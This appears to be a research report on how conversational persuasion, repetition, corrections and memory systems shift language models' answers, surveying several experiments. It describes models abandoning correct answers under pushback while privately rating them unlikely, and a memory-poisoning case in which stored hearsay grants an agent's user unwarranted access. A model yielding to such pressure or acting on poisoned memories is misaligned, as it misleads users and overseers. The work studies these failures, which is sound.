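Nguyen and colleagues found a case in which additional evidence had little extra effect. They asked Qwen-2.5 7B to rate 1,000 films from 0 to 9 after reading invented reviews. When four to ten reviews all leaned the same way, their combined persuasion score was about the average of their separate scores. Adding negative reviews barely changed the effect, while adding positive ones increased it slightly. This is reasonable for a rating, since ten reviews that each call a film quite good don't suggest that it is a masterpiece. But when the question is whether someone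 has an ability, more independent successes should make "yes" more likely.

The order of the text also mattered, which a simple sum doesn't account for. When Nguyen and colleagues placed one negative review among nine positive ones, it lowered the score more at the beginning or end than in the middle. They found this effect in all four sizes of Qwen-2.5 they tested, though it did not appear in the single rating the model gave. A user's three facts might likewise have more influence right before the question than in the middle of a long message.

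Repeating a claim can change a model's answer even though it adds no evidence. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of one claim. Some answers changed at once, some changed only after many repetitions, and others never changed. In each case, the effect eventually levelled off at a point that depended on the question and the model.

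Hu and colleagues also prove that this must happen in an idealised model with an unlimited context window. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. As identical copies of a text accumulate, they make up more of that average, which approaches the value the text contributes, so further copies eventually change almost nothing. If that value still favours the original answer, no amount of repetition will change the answer. Using an estimate of the value, they predicted whether a model would change its answer, and were right in about 80 to 86% of cases, averaged over the six models.

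A user who writes "you can reason" fifty times should therefore not expect fifty times the effect of writing it once. Three different facts could change the answer more than one fact repeated three times, because each can add new information. But nobody has tested this on a model's claims about itself.

### Ten rounds of argument

In most of these experiments, a model read a few sentences and answered at once, but a user who wants to convince a model is more likely to argue with it. Geng and colleagues studied such arguments using a second model in place of the user. They paired GPT-5 with Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek V3.1, all 2025 models.

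Each pair discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions about whether to answer a sensitive request. The dilemmas were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. In one, street artists want to hold a loud performance in a public square, although a backlog has delayed two of their permits. One model gave its position, the other spent ten rounds trying to change it, and the researchers then asked the first model again. They ran this with three random seeds, for about 180 trials per model and type of argument.

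In one condition the two models debated freely. In the others, Geng and colleagues told the persuading model to rely on one of five appeals that political scientists have studied in people:

- information, meaning relevant facts, data or research
- values, which connect the position to the listener's own moral principles
- norms, or what most people think or expect
- empathy, often through a story about someone affected
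- elite cues, meaning the support of respected people.

They measured the result by having the model choose between two opposing statements, rate its agreement from 0 to 100, and make a decision about the case. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model switched statements, the average number of points its rating moved away from its original side of the scale, and the percentage of trials in which its decision changed sides.

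| Appeal | GPT-5: statement | GPT-5: scale | GPT-5: decision | Claude 4 Sonnet: statement | Claude 4 Sonnet: scale | Claude 4 Sonnet: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free debate | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% |
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 | 43.3% | 27.2% | 19.6 | 37.8% |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 | 40.0% | 22.8% | 14.4 | 40.6% |
| Norms | 62.9% | 32.7 | 43.9% | 22.4% | 16.0 | 38.9% |
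| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 | 41.7% | 29.3% | 14.8 | 36.7% |
| Elite cues | 64.4% | 31.4 | 41.1% | 15.1% | 13.5 | 43.9% |

Persuasion can't explain all the switches. Geng and colleagues compared each answer with the one given before the conversation, not with one given after ten rounds about something else. Stances can change often without a persuasion tactic, as they did in the baseline trials of Jeong and colleagues. Some change is also likely because the paired models disagreed on the questions Geng and colleagues used, so a model may have had no firm answer to begin with. A model that picked a statement at random each time would switch in half of the trials.

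Each model faced a different opponent, so GPT-5's result partly reflects how well Claude argued and doesn't show that GPT-5 was simply easier to persuade. Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training often led it to refuse the safety questions, which made it more likely to persuade GPT-5 that a request could be harmful.

### Whether facts beat other appeals

Comparing the appeals with each other avoids most of these problems, because the questions, opponents and measures were the same for every appeal. The clearest result in favour of facts is that information made GPT-5 switch statements most often, seven percentage points more often than empathy did.

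That result doesn't hold across the other measures and models. On the agreement scale, GPT-5 moved furthest after appeals to values, and information ranked fourth of the five appeals. Claude 4 Sonnet did almost the opposite, switching statements most often after empathy but moving furthest on the scale after information. DeepSeek V3.1 switched least often after information (37.8%), compared with 42.2% after elite cues and 44.4% after free debate. GPT-OSS-120B switched in 23 to 24% of trials whatever the appeal.

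GPT-5's two rankings can both be right, because one measure counts how often the model changes sides and the other measures how far it moves on the scale. A model that goes from 45 to 55 crosses the middle and will probably choose the other statement, while one that goes from 10 to 45 moves much further without changing sides. The published averages don't show whether this explains the result, but facts may have changed GPT-5's choice on many questions where it was close to undecided, while appeals to values moved it further on questions where it had a stronger opinion.

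Geng and colleagues found that, for GPT-5 and Claude together, the type of appeal had a statistically significant effect on the chosen statement (p = 0.004) and the scale (p = 0.000003). This effect also differed significantly between the two models. No single type of appeal was best, and facts had no general advantage.

The type of appeal had no significant effect on decisions (p = 0.98). GPT-5's rates all lie between 40.0% and 43.9%, a difference of about seven trials in 180. When the researchers varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds, using information or empathy, the changes in chosen statements mostly came early, but the changes in decisions kept growing. A user who stops as soon as the model says it agrees may therefore change its decisions less than a longer argument would have.

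For the dilemmas, however, a "decision" was only what the model said it would do. In the street artists case, the model played a city official who could allow the performance, have the artists scale it down, or stop it. In the published example, it allowed the performance with a volume limit, a fixed end time and many other conditions. GPT-5-mini had to class this as support or opposition, and chose support. Classing such a compromise as one or the other is partly arbitrary, which may have added noise that hid small differences between the appeals.

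"Information" also included argument, because the persuading model chose its own facts and built a case around them over several rounds, much as a determined user does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 72.7% came from the facts and how much from the arguing. This report's opening example, with three facts in a single message, is closer to the one-sentence experiments.

### Reading, with the relevant sentences removed

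In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues tested the effect of facts more directly, without trying to persuade the model. They gave six models up to 80,000 words of political writing, such as Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* or John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and had the models summarise it. They asked the models for their positions on 51 topics, including gun control and student debt, before and after the reading. On average across 14 texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. GPT-OSS-120B changed the fewest, at 6.7%.

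This is better evidence of real influence than the switches in the debates, because the answers moved in the direction of the text. Random variation would not make a model's answers more conservative after a Scruton text and more progressive after a Rawls text. Conservative texts had the larger effect, probably because most of the models' original answers leaned progressive and so had more room to move in the conservative direction.

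This experiment measured behaviour by having the model use simulated tools. In one task it worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant. Grok 4's behaviour changed in 23.3% of cases and GPT-5's in 10.1%. Even these actions are open to interpretation. In one example, the judging model counted turning away an applicant without documents as support for stricter immigration controls, although any official following the rules might have done the same.

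In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng says Grok 4 was "trained on" the 80,000 words. This is misleading, because the words were only in the model's context window. Geng makes clear later in the article that the drift happened without any change to the model's parameters, so it belongs with the other effects of text in the context window, even though this text was long.

To test whether specific information caused the changes, Geng and colleagues took three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten of the political topics. For each topic, they used software to find the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest in meaning to the topic. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 then read either the text with those sentences blacked out or those sentences alone. If those sentences caused the changes, blacking them out should have made the changes smaller.

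Removing sentences from the texts had no consistent effect. After reading the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its positions on these topics. With 10, 50, 100 and 200 sentences removed, it changed 86.7%, 83.3%, 90.0% and 90.0%. With progressive texts, the figure was 70.0% for the full versions, 83.3% without the top 100 sentences and 53.4% without the top 200. DeepSeek's results were just as uneven. Each figure is based on only about 30 combinations of text and topic, so a single changed answer shifts it by about three points.

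Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text affects a model's answers more than its specific information on a topic. A model that has read a whole conservative book may answer a question about gun control in a conservative way even if the book never discusses guns. Both the masking results and the smaller changes after web research fit this explanation. When the models researched the same works on the web, they kept only short excerpts and summaries, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions.

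But Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its positions after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, exactly as many as after reading the full text. Removing either those sentences or everything else made little difference. The simplest explanation is that a long book repeats its argument many times, so either part is enough. If so, facts would have an influence that the masking could not detect. DeepSeek changed too few positions under any condition to help decide between the two explanations.

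The summaries complicate the test further. The researchers had asked each model to pick out the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so the model's own summary was in its context window when it answered the questions. A summary of a masked book would still convey the book's outlook, possibly in a more concentrated form.

Geng also writes in AIhub that more capable models often shifted more, which seems to contradict Du and colleagues' finding that larger models accept fewer falsehoods. Both could be true. A larger model may have learned more reliably that Paris is the capital of France and also take in more of a long book, and a political question has no correct answer to keep the model from shifting. But the evidence for Geng's claim is weak, because it compares only six models from five companies, and the models differ in much more than capability.

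The message with the three facts about AI discoveries also combines facts with framing. It lists evidence, but it also states the conclusion "you can reason" and makes clear which answer the user hopes for. To separate the two, a researcher could run some trials with the facts but without the conclusion, and others with the conclusion and three equally long facts about something irrelevant, such as the weather. If the answers changed as much with the irrelevant facts, the framing would be responsible for the change. Judging by the reading experiment, framing may well account for a good part of it.

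Geng and colleagues asked their final questions straight after the argument or the reading, so they didn't establish how long the changes last. The log-odds sum settles this only if someone deletes the facts. In an ordinary conversation, the facts stay in the context window as more exchanges follow, and the sum doesn't predict how much they will influence later answers.

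## Whether the change survives later turns

If the three facts lead a model to say that it can reason, that answer may not last through the conversation, even though the facts are still in the context window. It may fade after a few unrelated exchanges, reverse when someone argues the opposite, or weaken gradually as the window fills with other text. The answer can also last too long. If the user admits that one of the facts was false, the model may fail to drop whatever depended on it.

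### After unrelated exchanges

Jeong and colleagues ran a distractor test on three small models. They asked each model which of two opposing claims it agreed with more, for instance whether or not to pursue research on climate engineering. None of the 56 pairs of claims had an objectively correct side. Another model then wrote one sentence, of at most 28 words, for the side that the tested model had rejected. The sentence used one of five tactics:

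- a logical appeal
- the endorsement of an authority
- empirical evidence
- urgency, meaning time pressure
- anchoring, which starts with a demanding goal so that a milder one seems reasonable.

The model then had to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words, and name one consideration it would apply if the topic came up again. The researchers asked for its position, asked it eight unrelated questions, and then asked for its position again.

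The table gives the percentage of trials in which the position changed and stayed changed, changed and then went back, or never changed.

| Tactic | gpt-4.1-nano: persisted / faded / unchanged | mistral-nemo-12b: persisted / faded / unchanged | llama-3.1-8b: persisted / faded / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 / 29 / 20 | 33 / 6 / 62 | 87 / 1 / 13 |
| Logical appeal | 63 / 21 / 15 | 42 / 4 / 54 | 72 / 0 / 28 |
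| Authority | 69 / 21 / 10 | 44 / 7 / 49 | 75 / 1 / 24 |
| Evidence | 68 / 21 / 11 | 46 / 3 / 51 | 81 / 0 / 19 |
| Urgency | 66 / 24 / 9 | 42 / 4 / 54 | 66 / 0 / 34 |
| Anchoring | 65 / 24 / 10 | 43 / 6 / 51 | 68 / 1 / 32 |

Fading was common only in gpt-4.1-nano. In that model, 73 to 77% of the position changes that followed a tactic lasted through the distractors, compared with 64% of those that occurred without a tactic. The tactics therefore made its changes more frequent and somewhat more durable.

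Llama's results show why persistence needs a baseline. The 81% for evidence would look like lasting persuasion if the figure without any tactic weren't 87%. The effect of a tactic is the difference

E = P(persisted | tactic) − P(persisted | no tactic),

which is 12 to 18 percentage points for gpt-4.1-nano, 9 to 13 for Mistral, and −6 to −21 for Llama.

Chance can't explain Llama's baseline, because a model that picked a side at random each time would change sides and stay changed in only a quarter of trials. Something in the procedure probably made Llama switch sides. The requests to commit to a position are a plausible cause, since Jeong and colleagues also used them with neutral messages in their later experiments. The style set by the system prompt mattered too. With anchoring, Llama's position changed and stayed changed in 39% of trials when the prompt described it as "thoughtful and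 articulate", and in 79% when the prompt described it as "cooperative, balanced, and pragmatic".

On factual questions, a model has a correct answer to return to. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) checked that a model answered a question correctly in two wordings, then pressed it to accept a particular false answer. When it did, they continued the conversation from that point in several separate ways. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, accepted a false answer after ordinary disagreement in 47 cases. It gave the correct answer again in 24 of them when asked immediately, in 33 when asked after five neutral exchanges, and in 39 when asked in a new conversation. In this small sample, most of the false answer's remaining influence had therefore faded after five exchanges.

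Neither experiment tested this, but a claim about reasoning may behave more like these facts than like an opinion on climate engineering, because post-training gives the model a usual answer to return to.

### Whether persuasion changed later work

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affected what an agent did next. They gave an agent based on gpt-4.1-nano a web research or coding task unrelated to the disputed claim. Before the task, the agent had no conversation, one with a neutral message, or one with a persuasive message. These are the averages.

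| | No conversation | Neutral message | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Web research: pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Web research: different sites | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Coding: revisions | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

After the persuasive message, the agent's web research took 56% longer and covered 16% more sites than after the neutral one, while its coding took about half as long. Jeong and colleagues call this persuasion propagation. But on most of these measures, the agent worked much the same after the persuasive message as it did with no earlier conversation, and the unusual results came after the neutral message. So the neutral message may have changed the agent's work more than the persuasion did.

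The agent worked almost the same way whether or not it had changed its mind, though its work should have differed if the new position carried over. It made 3.2 searches on average and took 95 seconds when persuaded, compared with 3.0 searches and 98 seconds when not. A judging model rated the reports from persuaded runs about a tenth of a point lower on a five-point scale. Combinations of prompt style and tactic that persuaded the agent more often didn't reliably change its work more. This is weak evidence that an earlier argument affects later tasks, and even weaker evidence that the new position causes the effect.

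The agent's searches did change when Jeong and colleagues put the position into the task prompt. It made 3.2 searches when told that it believed a claim and should act accordingly, compared with 4.4 when told that it disbelieved the claim. Because the instruction accompanied the task, this result doesn't test persistence. A user's claim that a model can reason is also more relevant to a hard problem than a claim about university tenure is to research on quitting smoking. The experiment may therefore understate how much telling a model it can reason affects its later work.

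### Reversal under challenge

A challenge usually includes both a claim that the model is wrong and a different answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated these two parts by sending fixed follow-up messages to open models after they had answered short factual questions. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, initially got 119 of 200 quiz questions right. Tran then tried each message, starting from those same first answers each time.

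| Follow-up message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer again | 5 | 0 |
| That's correct, answer again | 8 | 2 |
| That's wrong, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 77 | 1 |
| That's wrong, plus a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 10 | 57 |
| That's wrong, plus the right answer | 15 | 65 |

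Supplying the right answer corrected most errors, whether or not the message also called the model wrong. Calling it wrong without offering an alternative corrected only 12 errors. Tran concludes that the supplied answer changes the model's answer and the accusation doesn't. This holds for correcting errors, across models and sets of questions. But the accusation alone also made the model give up 71 right answers, nearly as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did, so an accusation can evidently make the model drop an answer without leading it to a better one.

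When a question has only two answers, a user who rejects one also supplies the other. If a model says that it can reason and the user replies "I think that's wrong", the user has implied that it can't. Such self-descriptions may therefore be especially easy to reverse, although Tran tested only questions with many possible answers.

Dutta and colleagues put more pressure on the model over as many as four turns by contradicting it, confidently asserting a false answer, insisting on that answer and citing an authority. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer on 96% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Qwen 3.5 9B did so on 55%. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen 3.5 had all answered correctly, the 9B model accepted the false answer 45 percentage points less often than the 2B model.

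The wording of the challenge made a large difference too. Dutta and colleagues compared a standard one-message contradiction with 12 others, written independently by two people. The new versions lowered acceptance by 13 to 29 points on average, depending on the model. A reversal rate therefore applies to a particular script, and a different user might get a very different result.

Some reversals are reasonable, since a challenge can be evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, worked out how much a model ought to change. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. If the model has confidence p in its own answer and an adviser with accuracy r disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

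(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + r(1 − p)].

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and receives opposing advice that is 70% accurate, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its own earlier answer, its confidence changed by 2.58 times the calculated amount on average. A change that large would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Gemma also usually followed advice that was 50% accurate, which contains no information in a two-way choice, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

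Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this pattern is more specific than sycophancy, which should exaggerate the effects of both agreement and disagreement. They found that GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. Both models are now old, so the exact ratio matters less than the method, which separates a justified change of answer from an excessive one.

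### The effect of the model's own earlier answer

Models can also stick to an answer too firmly. In the same experiment, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes showed Gemma its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, but it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39% and 85%.

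Gemma changed its answers less often when it could see them, but this effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told it that the visible answer came from another model (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When they replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one on an easy task of choosing the even number, Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

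A model may repeat a new answer because its earlier reply is still in the transcript. In the distractor test, the transcript contained the model's agreement, its restatement and its first answer after the persuasion. The model could stay consistent with those replies even if the persuasive sentence no longer had any influence, so repetition by itself doesn't show that the model has a settled position.

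Dutta and colleagues came closer to separating the causes by editing 126 conversations in which small models had accepted a false answer. With the full history, the models answered 68 correctly. The number rose to 78 when the researchers replaced the user's last push with neutral text but kept the model's false reply, and to 96 when they deleted both messages. The model's own reply seems to have done more to preserve the error than the user's last message. But most of the benefit of clearing the history came from Llama 3.2 3B, and the other models showed no reliable effect.

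Of the 58 answers that were not correct with the full history, only 20 explicitly repeated the false claim. Another 36 hedged or declined to answer, and two gave some other answer. A test that scores answers only as correct or not would wrongly count all 58 as lasting persuasion.

A model's first reaction is also a poor guide to what it does later. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, a 2025 model, accepted the false answer in 62 of 67 cases and gave the right one all 62 times when asked again in the same conversation. Llama 3.2 3B accepted it about as readily, but returned to the right answer in only 24 of 300 cases. Dutta and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly, so the questions differed between models, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. Six larger or newer models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, returned to the right answer in 79 of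 87 cases.

A model that returns to the right answer may not keep it. Qwen 3.5 4B returned to the right answer in 185 of 199 cases when asked again immediately, but in only 129 when the question was reworded and asked after five neutral exchanges. The wording and the delay both changed, so either could explain the drop. A good test of whether a model has settled on an answer should therefore reword the question and hide the model's earlier replies, while keeping the user's facts visible.

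### Corrections and withdrawn facts

If the user then writes, "Sorry, the third fact was false," the correction adds text to the context window but doesn't remove the false fact.

In one test by Dutta and colleagues, three models had accepted a false answer in 115 cases. A plain statement of the true answer, with no evidence, got a correct reply in 108 of them. But when the user made another false correction and included a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered only 24 correctly. They seem to have followed the user's latest claim over better evidence. A successful retraction may therefore show only that the model accepts the most recent correction.

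A withdrawn statement can also keep influencing a model that accepts the correction. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found that the withdrawn value still shifted later predictions towards it in eight of nine open models. For example, if a statement added 1.0 to the log-odds of an answer and the correction removed only 0.8 (both numbers are invented), the top answer could change back while a small influence remained.

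Part of the explanation is that these models compute an internal state for each token as they reach it, and later tokens draw on those stored states. A later correction doesn't make the model recompute them. Ding demonstrated this most clearly with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A reader first assumes that the man hunted the deer, then has to abandon that reading at "ran". On average across 22 models, the abandoned reading still had about three quarters as much effect on the next sentence as a sentence in which the man does hunt the deer.

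In the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, Ding could remove almost all of this effect by replacing the stored states for "the deer". But in most models, the remaining influence of corrected facts came from the positions after the original statement, so the model had already carried the information into later text. Replacing only the states for the false statement would not have removed that influence.

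Models are also poor at withdrawing their own errors. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong when asked separate verification questions. Llama 3.1 8B took back about 26% of them on one set of questions and 15% on another. Qwen2.5 7B took back 11% and 3%, and OLMo 2 7B 13% and 1.5%. Users can't count on a model to reject a claim without being asked, even when it has the knowledge to do so.

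Tran tried several ways of correcting the 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when first asked again. Repeating the request up to the tenth turn corrected three of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Letting the model abstain didn't help much, because it abstained on 94% of its wrong answers but also on 62% of its right ones. Messages containing the right answer corrected 75 to 95% of the errors.

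A fresh chat didn't fix these errors because they came from training. When the false answers came from the conversation itself, as in the work of Dutta and colleagues, a fresh chat usually restored the right answer.

Tran then replaced the supplied answer with a sentence from a reference document. Across four models, sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67 to 76% of the errors, compared with 2 to 12% for sentences without it. The models also kept only 30 to 78% of their right answers after reading sentences that lacked the answer. A user withdrawing a false fact will therefore probably do better to state the correct one than to say "ignore what I said", which gives the model no replacement.

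### When measures of confidence disagree

A researcher might hope to tell a settled answer from a superficial one by measuring the model's confidence. Tran used four measures on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B:

- stated confidence, the number the model gives when asked
- likelihood, or how probable the model finds the words of its own answer
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true
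- a probe of the model's internal activity, trained to predict whether its first answers were correct and then left unchanged.

The table gives the average change in each measure after a follow-up message.

| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| That's wrong, plus a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
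| That's wrong, plus the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

Telling the model to "answer again" gives it no evidence, yet its confidence appears to fall on one measure, rise on two others and stay about the same on the fourth. Tran suggests that stated confidence mostly falls with the number of turns, while likelihood rises because the model repeats itself more fluently. The probe seems to have tracked whether the model would keep its answer. It can't have been tracking truth, because its score rose by 0.38 on errors that the model kept.

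P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, is the most informative measure of persuasion. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85. The model stated the new answer while rating it very unlikely to be true, which looks much more like compliance than a change of position. There were only 30 such cases in one small model, but researchers could easily apply the same check to the claim "I can reason".

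Because the measures disagree, a researcher could report that the same conversation made a model more confident or less confident, depending on which measure they chose. The disagreement seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single number can predict most of a strong model's answers about a case, but they tested more capable models and didn't challenge them between questions.

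Stated confidence fell consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B. The rise in the probe's output on persistent errors extended to questions outside its training data only in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The overall disagreement between the measures also appeared in other models.

### As the conversation grows

These experiments used short delays. Jeong and colleagues tested models after eight unrelated exchanges, and Dutta and colleagues after at most ten. Current Claude models can read up to a million tokens at once, so in a real conversation, far more text can follow the user's facts.

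The effect of the facts may weaken as the conversation grows, because attention heads average over the earlier tokens. If every token had equal weight, 100 tokens of facts would make up 10% of the average in a window of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% in a window of 100,000. In practice, heads give more weight to relevant tokens, so a later question about reasoning could still draw heavily on the facts.

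More text can also strengthen a change if it supports the same view. Geng and colleagues had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political writing. Longer reading generally led to larger changes in the models' stated positions when the texts were conservative, but most of the change came early when they were progressive. To measure only how a change weakens, a researcher would have to add tens of thousands of unrelated tokens after the facts and ask again at several points, which none of these experiments did.

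### Changes inside the model

All of these tests except Tran's probe rely on the model's output. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked at whether the model's internal activity changes too. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activity as the model read the "yes" or "no". A simple classifier then learned to distinguish true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

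Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

added up over all the questions. A positive margin means that the activity for true answers looks more "factual" to the classifier, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

The classifier might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. To reduce this risk, the researchers also trained it on conversations in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for false answers. They then had the model read existing conversations as if it had taken part in them, including one in which an assistant discussed its own consciousness and another in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

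In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The percentage of correct answers changed similarly.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | |
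| Chakras | 78% | | 0% |

In the consciousness figures, denying consciousness counts as the correct answer, which is disputable. The chakra questions are less ambiguous. The identity questions, such as whether the model is a large language model, are the closest to a claim about reasoning. The chakra conversation also led the model to answer many of them incorrectly.

These results show that a conversation can change how a model internally represents a claim as well as what it says, which answers alone can't show. Xiros and colleagues found mostly the opposite for hints about unsolvable problems, where the model's internal assessment changed much less than its reply. However, they used short hints about mathematics and trained their probe on every version of the prompt.

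Even a change in a model's internal activity may not last. When Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma read a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the role changed. It also flipped in conversations that Gemma had not written, so the model didn't need to reach the new position itself. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that the model is role-playing, and that its internal activity adapts to whatever part the transcript gives it.

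The experiment used only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, and mainly one 2025 model. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and slight in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues measured activity after adding the answer, so they couldn't show that this activity causes the model to choose one answer over another. The results still mean that a probe can't establish whether three facts have convinced a model that it can reason, because the probe's reading could flip as soon as the model takes the other side.

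## What carries over into a new conversation

A conversation can change a model's internal activity, but it leaves the weights as they were. Suppose a user writes "I've read that this model can solve research problems", gets the model to agree and closes the chat. What reaches the next chat depends on the software around the model:

1. The app usually keeps the old chat in the user's history, outside the model's context window.
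2. During the chat or afterwards, a program, often the model itself, may write a note about it.
3. When the user opens a new chat, the software builds a new window from the company's system prompt, any notes it selects and the user's first message.
4. The claim can affect the model's answers only if it is in this window or the model finds it by searching the old chats.

The average effect of the claim on a new conversation is therefore roughly

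s × r × E,

where s is the chance that the system stores the claim, r is the chance that it puts the stored claim into the new window, and E is the effect of the stored wording once the model reads it. If s is 0.3, r is 0.5 and E is a rise of 0.2 in the probability of "yes" (all invented), the average rise is only 0.03.

The wording can also change on the way. These examples are invented.

| Route | What the new window might contain | What happened to the claim |
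|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | "User believes this model can solve research problems." | Attributed to the user |
| Search of past chats | The original message, if the model searches for it | Intact or absent |
| Summary of a long session | "Model can solve research problems." | Shortened, with "I've read that" dropped |
| An agent's own notes | "Attempt research problems in full before calling them open." | Turned into an instruction |
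| System prompt | A sentence about the model's ability | Written by the company, whatever the user said |

### Saved memories and old chats

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two memory systems. The older one keeps a list of separate items, which ChatGPT saves at the user's request or by itself. The newer one continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the history only when older context seems likely to help, so a stored claim about research problems might come back in a chat about a conjecture but not in one about dinner. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for factual recall, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, so ChatGPT still failed to recall about one fact in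 six.

Claude now saves separate topics while the user is chatting, so the next conversation can use them immediately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, still available on Enterprise plans, writes a summary across chats every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats when the user asks, and the search appears in the conversation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, shares the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so a remark in a chat could reach an agent working on a long task.

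Gemini keeps statements that users enter in its settings or ask it to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It can also refer to past chats. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* says this feature was on by default when it launched with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These systems mainly look for facts about the user. Anthropic lists the user's role, projects, contacts and preferences, and one of Google's examples is "Remember that I don't own a car." A claim about the model fits none of these categories well, so the software may drop it or record it as the user's belief. Explicitly asking the model to remember the claim should make the software more likely to store it.

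Deleting a chat may not delete a claim the user made in it, because ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a saved memory from a deleted conversation. To remove a claim from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source that repeats it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the claim less. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude users can read, edit and delete each topic in the settings, or reset the whole memory. Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes it from the account's activity record, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, but saved information must be deleted separately under "Personal context".

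A user who wants to question ChatGPT without any of these notes can open a temporary chat and set it to "Unpersonalized", which uses no memories or custom instructions.

### What a note leaves out

"I've read that this model can solve research problems" is hearsay, but a note of it can easily leave out "I've read that". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) explains that developers tune memory systems to use few tokens, respond quickly and retrieve the right answer, all of which favour cutting words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, dates and the names of sources. Summaries of long sessions are under the same pressure, and they can also preserve a mistaken verdict. DeepSeek's summaries, for example, called a security milestone impossible, though DeepSeek later reached it.

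*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which someone tells an agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system stores that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step gives her access she never had. Kwon also labelled a set of stored memories. A lost hedge, source or similar qualification accounted for 55% of the bad memories made from conversational hearsay, but only 7% of those made from business email. When Kwon ran a checking program on mem0, a memory system for AI agents, the program flagged five of eight memories made from hedged hearsay. About a quarter of its flags on real output are false alarms, so this result shows that the problem exists but is a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

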